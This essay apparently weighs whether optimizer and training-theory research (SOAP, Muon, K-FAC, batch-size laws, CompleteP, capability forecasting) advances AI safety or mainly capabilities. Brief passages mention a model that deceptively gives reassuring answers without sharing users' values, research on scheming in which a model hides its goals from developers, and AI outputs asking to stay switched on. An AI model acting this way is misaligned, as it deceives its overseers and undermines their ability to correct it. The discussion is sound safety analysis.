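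The simpler edit, removing small singular values, worked nearly as well as K-FAC on the 7-billion-parameter model and raised perplexity slightly less, which weakens the case for curvature. K-FAC had a clearer advantage on the 1-billion-parameter model, where 28% of the quotes survived it and 40% survived the simpler edit. It also did better on an image classifier that had memorized wrong labels, raising accuracy on new images from 67.0% to 71.7%, while the simpler edit raised it only to 67.8%. Merullo and colleagues also expect that memorized text could resurface after further training. Because the K-FAC edit acts on rarely used directions in general, a developer could not use it in this form to remove knowledge of one dangerous subject and leave the rest intact.

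*Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports a similar limit for image generators, using curvature with respect to the model's inputs instead of its weights. Curvature on new images separated from curvature on training images when the model began to memorize. But the curvature at a single image did not show how many copies of that image were in the training data.

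### Did these tools need Harvard's research?

Neither tool depends on the Harvard papers. The influence study appeared in August 2023, over a year before SOAP. Merullo and colleagues cite the 2015 paper on K-FAC and none of Harvard's work on optimizers. They also didn't need a way to estimate curvature with less compute. They collected their statistics from about 20 million tokens, which takes roughly 8 × 10<sup>17</sup> operations for a 7-billion-parameter model, or about a quarter of the compute used in the 150-million-parameter Harvard run described at the start.

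The correlation matrices and eigenvectors that a developer already has for every layer from training with SOAP are a poor substitute for K-FAC's. SOAP computes them from the correct next tokens and batch-averaged gradients, the two shortcuts that Morwani and colleagues found to be less accurate. K-FAC draws the next token from the model's own predictions, and the Harvard finding gives safety researchers another reason to keep doing this. The Harvard measurements of how eigenvalues fall off in a language model might also help them choose $\lambda$, which determines how many flat directions the formula ignores.

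The history of K-FAC supports the safety value of optimizer research better than any current use of SOAP does. James Martens and Roger Grosse designed K-FAC to train networks faster. Eight years later, Grosse was using a corrected version of it to study why an AI system outputs requests to stay switched on. Harvard's results could find a similar use, but it is hard to judge how likely that is from one example.

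### Does the optimizer change what a model learns?

Martens is also a co-author of *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025), which argues against the field's habit of judging optimizers mainly by speed. Every good optimizer ends up at the same place on a bowl-shaped loss surface, which has one lowest point, but a neural network's loss surface has many low points, and different optimizers can reach different ones. Two models could therefore have the same loss but differ in what they remember or how they handle unfamiliar inputs.

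The researchers illustrated this with Shampoo. They trained a small network on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Although they tuned each optimizer separately, the network trained with Shampoo performed better on the earlier versions afterward than those trained with AdamW or SGD. In a second test, a network learned the digits two at a time. It kept some accuracy on earlier pairs with Shampoo, but with Adam it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and a lower learning rate did not help.

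Pascanu and colleagues suggest that a diagonal method adjusts each weight as if the others were fixed, so it overshoots and disrupts what the network has already learned. They think a non-diagonal method such as Shampoo avoids much of this. They also describe an optimizer that multiplies each weight's update by a power of the weight's own size, so small weights hardly change and the trained network has many weights near zero. Training is slower, but they argue that a developer might accept this to get a desired property.

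The researchers raise two objections to their own work. A developer might get the same effect by changing the network's design, and it may be better to let a model learn from data than to build in preferences by hand. Their experiments also used tiny networks, so the results may not carry over to language models.

### Muon and rare facts

Muon gives equal weight to every direction of an update, which should help a model learn rare facts. In a simple theory of memory, a layer stores each fact as a separate direction in its weight matrix. The more often a fact appears in the training data, the larger its singular value in the gradient. Muon sets every singular value to 1, so the layer learns common and rare facts at the same rate.

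In *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved this for a one-layer model and tested it on a 160-million-parameter transformer. They trained the transformer to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, some of whom appeared far more often than others. Muon and Adam both learned the facts about frequently seen people almost perfectly, but Muon learned those about rarely seen people faster and more evenly. SGD did worst. Using Muon only on the layers thought to store facts gave most of the benefit.

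It is hard to tell whether Muon favors rare facts or just trains faster. Models learn rare facts last, so a model trained with a faster optimizer will have learned more of them at any given step. Comparing the optimizers at equal overall accuracy would better separate the two explanations. Adam may also have been at a disadvantage. In a related test on web text, Muon reached a loss of 3.57 after 10,000 steps and Adam reached 3.92, a much larger gap than a 1.4-fold saving in tokens would normally produce.

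Better memory for rare facts could be good or bad for safety. A model might remember more about uncommon languages or medical conditions, but also more about a dangerous technique that appears in only a few documents.

### Muon and simple patterns

Gradient descent tends to learn strong, simple patterns first and add weaker ones later. Many researchers believe that this simplicity bias helps networks generalize. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, argue that Muon loses it. In a two-layer network without nonlinearities, let $x$ be how much of a pattern the network has learned and $s$ the pattern's full strength. Up to constants, gradient descent and a simplified Muon without momentum follow

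$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(s-x) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = \sqrt{x}\ \ \text{until } x = s$$

If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1 and both start at 0.0001, gradient descent learns half of the strong pattern by time 2.6 but half of the weak one only by time 9.2. Under the simplified Muon, both patterns grow along the same curve, and the weak one is fully learned first because it only has to reach 1, while the strong one has to reach 4.

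To look for practical consequences, the researchers then trained two-layer transformers to count in steps of different sizes around a circle of eight numbers. The training data included steps of 1, 2 and 3 forwards, but only 1 and 3 backwards. A transformer trained with SGD also learned to count backwards in steps of 2, while one trained with Muon did not.

In another test, each image of a handwritten digit contained an added pixel whose position revealed the digit. Muon relied on this pixel more than SGD did when it was faint, but when it was bright, SGD relied on it too much and Muon did better. So a simplicity bias helps only if the pattern developers want a model to learn is also the easiest one to learn.

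Most of these experiments compared Muon with SGD, which developers do not use to train large language models. Dragutinović and colleagues acknowledge that they did not answer the question at larger scales, though they cite a separate study in which GPT-2 memorized more when trained with Muon than with Adam.

Jacobs and Burkholz replied in *From Parallel to Sequential* (October 2026) that the noise in small batches restores the simplicity bias. If Muon keeps only the sign of the gradient in a single direction, each update there is +1 or −1. When the true gradient is a tenth of the typical noise, the sign is right about 54% of the time and wrong 46%, so the average update is 0.08. When the true gradient is half as large, the average is 0.04. Averaged over many steps, Muon's updates are again proportional to the gradient, and strong patterns grow faster than weak ones.

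They tested this on real networks by measuring effective rank, roughly the number of directions that a weight matrix uses. In a vision transformer, the effective rank of one part of the attention mechanism rose by about 42% from the smallest batch to the largest. In a 162-million-parameter language model, batches four times as large raised the total effective rank by 0.6%, or 0.3% when the learning rate grew with the batch. Both increases are in the direction the theory predicts, but the effect in the language model was tiny.

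If the effect is larger elsewhere, research on batch size becomes relevant to safety, because matrix-based optimizers let developers use batches with much less noise, which would weaken the simplicity bias further. The evidence on related optimizers conflicts. Pascanu and colleagues found that Shampoo led to representations with a lower effective rank than AdamW's, while Wang and colleagues found that Muon led to weight matrices with a higher effective rank than Adam's. They measured different things on very different networks, so it is too early to say what matrix-based optimizers do in general.

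### Flatter pretraining and forgetting

Developers change a pretrained model in several later stages, each of which can damage what it learned before. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced this damage by steering pretraining towards flatter parts of the loss surface, where a given change to the weights raises the loss less. One of their methods, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), lowers the worst loss in a small neighborhood around the current weights instead of the loss at those weights. Standard SAM needs two gradient calculations per step, which roughly doubles the compute.

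On models of 20 to 150 million parameters, pretraining toward flatter minima led to up to 80% less forgetting after fine-tuning on five datasets. The advantage of SAM grew with the amount of pretraining data. The researchers then added a short stage with SAM to an OLMo-2 1B checkpoint that had already trained on 4 trillion tokens. This stage reduced forgetting by 31% after training on mathematics problems and by 40% after compressing the weights to four bits each.

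A higher peak learning rate also helped, even though it made the pretraining loss worse. A higher rate lowers the stability limit on curvature, $2/\eta$, which forces the model into flatter regions. Seesaw and Harvard's anytime schedules affect how high the learning rate stays late in training, but Meterez and colleagues compared them with cosine schedules by loss, which would not reveal an effect on later forgetting.

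Watts and colleagues measured whether general abilities survive, not whether safe behavior does. If flatness protects whatever a model has learned, it could also protect things developers want to remove, such as dangerous knowledge from pretraining. A final stage of safety training that favors flatness might make refusals harder to undo, but their experiments applied SAM only before the later training.

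The experiments on forgetting, rare facts and simple patterns give a developer who switches from AdamW to Muon a reason to repeat its safety tests. The developer cannot predict the results from these experiments, because they did not measure refusals of harmful requests or emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave more widely.

### Forecasting benchmark scores from compute

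A reliable forecast of a model's abilities would give developers and governments time to prepare before a dangerous model exists. Kakade and Hanlin Zhang, the critical batch size paper's lead author, worked on such forecasts with two researchers at Stanford. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked how well a model with a given amount of pretraining compute can score on a benchmark after all later training. The Kempner Institute listed the paper under "AI innovation", next to *Anytime Pretraining*.

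They used about 5,000 existing evaluations of open models and ran more than 2,000 new ones. Models with the same compute often have very different scores, so the researchers estimated a boundary that 98% of models do not exceed. With $C$ for pretraining compute and $\sigma$ for an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, the boundary is

$$q(C) = y_0 + K\,\sigma(a + b\log_{10} C)$$

The other four letters are constants fitted to each benchmark. At 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the boundary is 83% on a test of following instructions, 54% on hard mathematics problems and 42% on graduate-level science questions.

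To test the forecasts, the team fitted the curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On mathematics, and to a lesser extent on instruction following, more new models exceeded the boundary than the intended 2%. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model rose from 3% to 94% on mathematics, but only from 15% to 52% on a test of broad knowledge. The boundary advanced mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute, so part of the rise in mathematics probably came from training small models on more data.

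By choosing which models to test, the researchers also recovered nearly the same boundaries with about 20% of the full evaluation budget, and with 5% on two benchmarks. A safety institute with limited computing power could use this approach to track how the best attainable scores change.

The forecast has a serious weakness as an early warning, because it works best when progress is steady and a warning is most valuable when a new training method causes a jump. Zhang and colleagues say that such a method would appear in their framework as a series of new models above the predicted boundary. The framework would therefore detect the jump only after developers had built those models. Compute also adds less information than the curves suggest. On later models, the average calibration error was 2.2 percentage points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute.

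### From loss to ability to behavior

The forecast starts from compute and skips loss, which the rest of the Harvard theory describes. Researchers can predict loss well, as Li and Maddison did with their quadratic formula. But loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a large change in one ability can have little effect on it. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some dangerous skill, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 5 to 1. The average loss falls by only 0.0004, which is too little to notice.

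Gradual improvement can also produce a sudden jump in what a model can do. If a task takes 20 steps and every one must be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task about 1% of the time. At 95% per step, it succeeds 36% of the time. Training after pretraining makes a model's abilities harder still to predict. Zhang and colleagues found that pretrained models were already close to the boundary on knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. For those two abilities, pretraining loss does little to predict how well the finished model will perform.

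Forecasting how a model will behave is harder still, because a model's abilities don't determine how it will use them. A model that can write working malware may refuse or comply, depending on training that barely changes its score on a coding test. Grosse and colleagues describe an extreme case, in which a model gives harmless answers because it has learned what users find reassuring, without sharing their values. They thought this very unlikely for the models of 2023 but hard to rule out, since such a model's answers could look just like a safe model's.

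## Should people who want AI to be safe do or fund this work?

A funder whose only aim is safer AI has little reason to pay for faster optimizers, because their measured benefits are all in capabilities and companies already pay to develop them. Such a funder has a better reason to support research on how training shapes what a model learns, which overlaps with some of the Harvard theory. The Harvard researchers present their work as a science of pretraining, not as safety research, so it would be unfair to fault them if it contributes little to safety.

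Nobody seems to have published an assessment of the Harvard work in these terms. The existing arguments concern other research, or deep learning theory in general. Applying them to SOAP, the batch-size law and CompleteP requires inference, and the people who made the arguments might disagree with the results.

### Capabilities externalities

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, distinguish a model's safety from its general capabilities, such as reasoning and accuracy on typical tasks. A more capable model makes fewer mistakes, but it can also do more harm if misused and may be harder to control. Raising a safety score by making a model better at everything therefore has a mixed effect on safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the added general ability a capabilities externality.

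Hendrycks and Mazeika ask safety researchers to measure how much a method improves a safety metric and how much it improves general ability. Their example is anomaly detection, in which an image classifier has to notice unusual inputs. More accurate classifiers tend to be better at this, but some methods improve detection without substantially raising accuracy, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count those as clearer progress on safety.

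Researchers have made only the second of these measurements for SOAP, and it shows a gain. To make the first, they could train models to the same loss with AdamW and with SOAP, give both the same safety training, and compare how often the models refuse harmful requests.

Hendrycks and Mazeika do not oppose capabilities research, and they expect humanity to need more capable AI eventually. But they say safety researchers can leave that work to others because so many people already do it. Some funders apply a similar rule. The National Science Foundation's safety program excludes proposals that increase safety mainly by improving standard performance metrics, according to *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* excludes work aimed mainly at making AI agents more capable without a clear safety motivation. The National Science Foundation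 also supports Harvard's optimization research, but it funds science for many reasons besides safety.

A strict rule against advancing capabilities can reject valuable work. Suppose one project adds 1 unit of safety and nothing to capabilities, while another adds 20 units of safety and 2 of capabilities. The smaller project has the better ratio of safety to capabilities, which Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest improving. But if each unit of capabilities cancels $x$ units of safety, the net benefits are 1 and $20 - 2x$, so the larger project is better whenever $x$ is below 9.5. This argument doesn't justify work on an optimizer that advances capabilities and has no safety benefit, because its net effect is negative for any positive $x$.

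### Safetywashing

Improvements in general ability can also look like progress on safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks into a single capabilities score, weighting the benchmarks so that the combined score varied most between models. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking by this score matched their rankings on various safety benchmarks.

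Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test that many people use to measure alignment with human preferences, had a 79% correlation with the capabilities score and an 80% correlation with training compute. The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 68% with one another. That comparison slightly exaggerates the overlap between MT-Bench and capabilities, because a combined score contains less noise than a single benchmark. Still, a developer could improve its MT-Bench result just by training a larger model. Ren and colleagues use the term safetywashing for presenting such general improvements as safety research.

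A better optimizer acts much like extra compute, so a developer who switched from AdamW to SOAP would probably get a model that scores higher on MT-Bench too. Calling that higher score an advance in alignment would be safetywashing, and the Harvard researchers have made no such claim. A funder would come closer to safetywashing by counting SOAP as safety research just because the theory behind it improves people's understanding of training.

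The correlation method can show that a benchmark mostly measures general ability, but a low correlation does not make a benchmark useful. The method also cannot assess a theorem about batch size, because a theorem has no benchmark score. Whether this kind of theory helps safety depends on what people could do with it.

### Does safety need a theory of training?

Simon, Kunin and colleagues argue that it does in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026). They call the emerging theory "learning mechanics". It would describe training through averages and make numerical predictions that experiments can test, much as physics does for large numbers of particles. Two of the 14 authors are at Harvard, including Blake Bordelon, the first author of the 2023 work on transfer across depth.

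Simon and colleagues expect that governments will need to regulate AI to some extent, and point out that this is hard when nobody can describe the technology clearly. A theory could identify which quantities matter. It could also support mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes. Researchers in that field often assume that each concept corresponds to a direction in the network's internal signals, and that only a few concepts are active at once. If a theory showed when training produces this structure, these researchers would know when their tools might miss something. Simon and colleagues also expect that people will need to oversee AI systems to some extent, and a theory that people can understand would help them avoid relying on AI to police itself.

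Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, makes a similar case from the history of the steam engine. Engineers built steam engines before they understood them, and preventing disasters required a science of how the engines worked.

On this view, a theory that eventually helps safety may at first look like optimizer research. Researchers can test a theory of training only against training runs, where loss, learning rate and batch size are the easiest things to measure. Correctly predicting the best learning rate also saves developers from having to search for it. Simon and colleagues cite SOAP, Shampoo and Muon as examples of optimizers motivated by theory, and they cite the CompleteP paper for extending hyperparameter transfer to depth. On this view, the speed-ups count as evidence that the theory is right.

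But researchers could also choose tests that don't make anything faster, such as predicting which abilities a model will lose in fine-tuning, or when bad behavior learned on one task will spread to others. The Harvard optimizer papers mostly predict loss. Simon and colleagues place learning mechanics farthest from the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals, with interpretability in between. They answer several objections to their program, but don't discuss whether it will mainly speed up AI.

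Others doubt that the theory will be of much use to anyone. *Quick paper review* argues that the field has mostly explained facts that were already known. It names rules such as μP as the main exception, but adds that people could have found these by experiment or from toy models. It also objects that learning mechanics doesn't try to uncover the algorithms a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. If this is right, the theory has done little for safety, but it hasn't sped up AI much either.

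*Thoughts on learning mechanics*, by a researcher in the field who likes the program, describes a more specific gap. The researcher understands well what SGD and Adam do during training, but not why some optimizers produce networks that generalize better. Safety depends more on generalization, because a model has to behave well in situations its training did not cover.

At least one safety funder, Open Philanthropy, has paid for theory about generalization. In its 2025 guide for applicants, it asked for research on inductive biases, the tendency of training to favor some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. For instance, it wanted to know how likely training is to produce scheming, in which a model hides its real goals from its developers. It preferred experiments to theory wherever experiments could answer the question, and it required applicants to check that their theoretical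 claims were not commonly violated in real networks. The Harvard tests of the quadratic model are a good example of such checking, but the studies of whether Muon weakens the bias towards simple patterns are closer to the subject Open Philanthropy asked about.

Even theory meant to make AI safer can make it more capable. Dan Murfet, who works on singular learning theory, a mathematical approach to how networks learn, thinks the theory could do both. If researchers understood why scaling laws hold, they might be able to change them so that loss falls faster as models grow.

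### Is one academic group too small to matter?

Paul Christiano made the best-known version of this argument, about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023) quotes him as saying that it would have become increasingly inevitable that others would develop RLHF, and that safety research generally contributes only a small part of total capabilities progress.

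Conjecture, an AI company that works on alignment, replied that ideas that seem obvious can go unused for a long time. It also argued that a small advance now has large effects later because progress is roughly exponential, and that if every alignment researcher dismissed their own effect as small, the effects would add up.

SOAP's history supports the reply about unused ideas, since a nearly identical method sat in the appendix of a Google paper for more than three years. The reply about exponential growth is weaker. At the sixfold yearly rate, an extra improvement of 1% brings a later level of AI forward by about two days, whether that level is one year away or ten, even though the gap in capability keeps widening. The date would move further only if the discovery also sped up later research.

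Conjecture is right that small effects add up. A hundred such improvements would bring the date forward by almost seven months if none overlapped. But small contributions to safety add up too, so a researcher choosing between projects should compare how much a year of work on each would add to capabilities and to safety.

The argument that this work adds little to AI capabilities is fairly strong for SOAP, because all matrix-based optimizers together are worth a few months of progress at most and developers would have had Muon anyway. But any indirect benefit to safety from SOAP would also be small, which weakens the case for funding it as safety research.

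### Publishing or withholding

Safety researchers' arguments about publication have mainly concerned interpretability. According to a comment on *Interpretability externalities case study*, one reason was H3, an alternative to the transformer that some of them saw as a capabilities advance resulting from interpretability research. The commenter did not think H3 should change anyone's mind much in either direction.

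*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* recommends "differential publishing", in which researchers publish most work widely but first show work with high potential to advance capabilities to a few trusted people and organizations. According to the post, interpretability has caused very few capability gains so far, but this will probably change if the tools improve, because a better understanding of networks would help with both safety and capabilities.

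The post also collects other researchers' opinions. Nate Soares would ideally create a large community that shares its findings only among its members and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. Neel Nanda opposes that much secrecy and thinks the choice of project matters more, since research that would do direct harm if published is probably not worth doing. Stephen Casper also suggests often avoiding projects that are too risky to publish, and notes that basic research on machine learning raises the same worry as interpretability.

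Not everyone sees better models as a drawback. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* credits the close study of attention mechanisms with many fundamental improvements to models, and calls for more methods that use analysis to improve them.

Under differential publishing, the Harvard researchers would have shown SOAP to a few people first, because it advances capabilities much more directly than most interpretability research does. But secrecy delays others only if they are unlikely to find something equivalent soon, and Muon appeared within three weeks of SOAP. Publishing the theory without the code would not have delayed them much either, since the algorithm has only eight steps. Withholding CompleteP could have delayed others for longer, but Cerebras staff co-wrote the paper, and the company has a commercial interest in people training models efficiently.

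Publication also helps people outside the leading companies. The Apple researchers used the batch-size law to compare training datasets fairly, and a university or safety institute that trains its own models could do the same. If companies kept all such findings private, outside experts would know less about how quickly a company could train a new model. But evaluators mostly test finished models, so a faster optimizer does little for them. Smaller developers benefit more, but helping them is also riskier, because cheaper training lets more organizations build models with dangerous abilities.

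### SOAP, the batch-size law and CompleteP

Of this work, SOAP speeds up training most directly and explains the least about trained models. Its underlying proof relates the algorithms Shampoo and Adafactor, and would hold whether the trained model was honest or deceptive. A safety funder had no good reason to fund SOAP, though building it probably did little harm, because developers also have Muon, another fast optimizer. The earlier Harvard paper on Shampoo's exponent fits the case for theory better, because it improved understanding without making any optimizer faster.

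The batch-size law does more to explain training than to speed it up. It contains no new algorithm, and a developer without it could find a good batch size by trial and error. It contributes to capabilities mainly by reducing that search and helping developers plan runs on many chips.

The law might also help governments estimate the shortest time in which a developer could complete a large training run. For a run on 30 trillion tokens, the law gives a critical batch size of about 49 million tokens, which means about 612,000 steps, or five weeks at an assumed five seconds per step. But Microsoft used batches of 134 million tokens for a run of this length, which needs only 224,000 steps, or 13 days at the same assumed speed. An inspector who treated the law as a firm limit would therefore have expected far more warning than the real run might have given. The law would need testing on newer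 optimizers and mixture-of-experts models before anyone relied on it for this purpose.

CompleteP falls between the other two. It saves some compute, but the argument for it is about lazy learning in deep networks, which is closer to the question of what a model learns than anything in SOAP's proof.

CompleteP could also make some safety experiments more reliable. Suppose a study finds that larger models deceive users more often than small ones. Size could be the cause, or the researchers may have chosen poor settings for the larger models. Rules that keep settings near-optimal at every size would make the second explanation less likely. Because other groups were less likely to find CompleteP soon, the researchers who developed it have more responsibility for its benefits and harms. However, few developers have documented using it.

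### Funding measurement instead of algorithms

A safety funder can support measurement without paying for new optimizers. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has a program to improve tests of AI capabilities. *Improving capability evaluations for AI governance*, which describes the program, says that researchers do not yet understand how many capabilities scale or how later training will affect performance. The benchmark forecasts that Kakade and Hanlin Zhang worked on address both questions. A funder could also pay researchers to compare refusals, forgetting and knowledge of rare facts across models trained to the same loss with different optimizers.

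Such comparisons have less commercial value than speed, so companies are less likely to pay for them. Open Philanthropy used a similar test in the part of its 2025 program on models that do more of their reasoning in readable text. Applicants had to do more than companies already had an incentive to do. Optimizer research would usually fail this test, because a developer profits directly from cheaper training. General theory also has some commercial backing. The AI company Imbue, where Simon also works, supported the research on learning mechanics, according to its *Learning mechanics*.

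Measurements can still speed up AI. Kakade's full Gauss-Newton optimizer was too slow for practical use, but it showed developers where to look for further gains. Algorithms can also help safety, as K-FAC did. A funder can reduce this risk by choosing what to measure, since a study of refusals is much less useful for designing a faster optimizer than a study of curvature.
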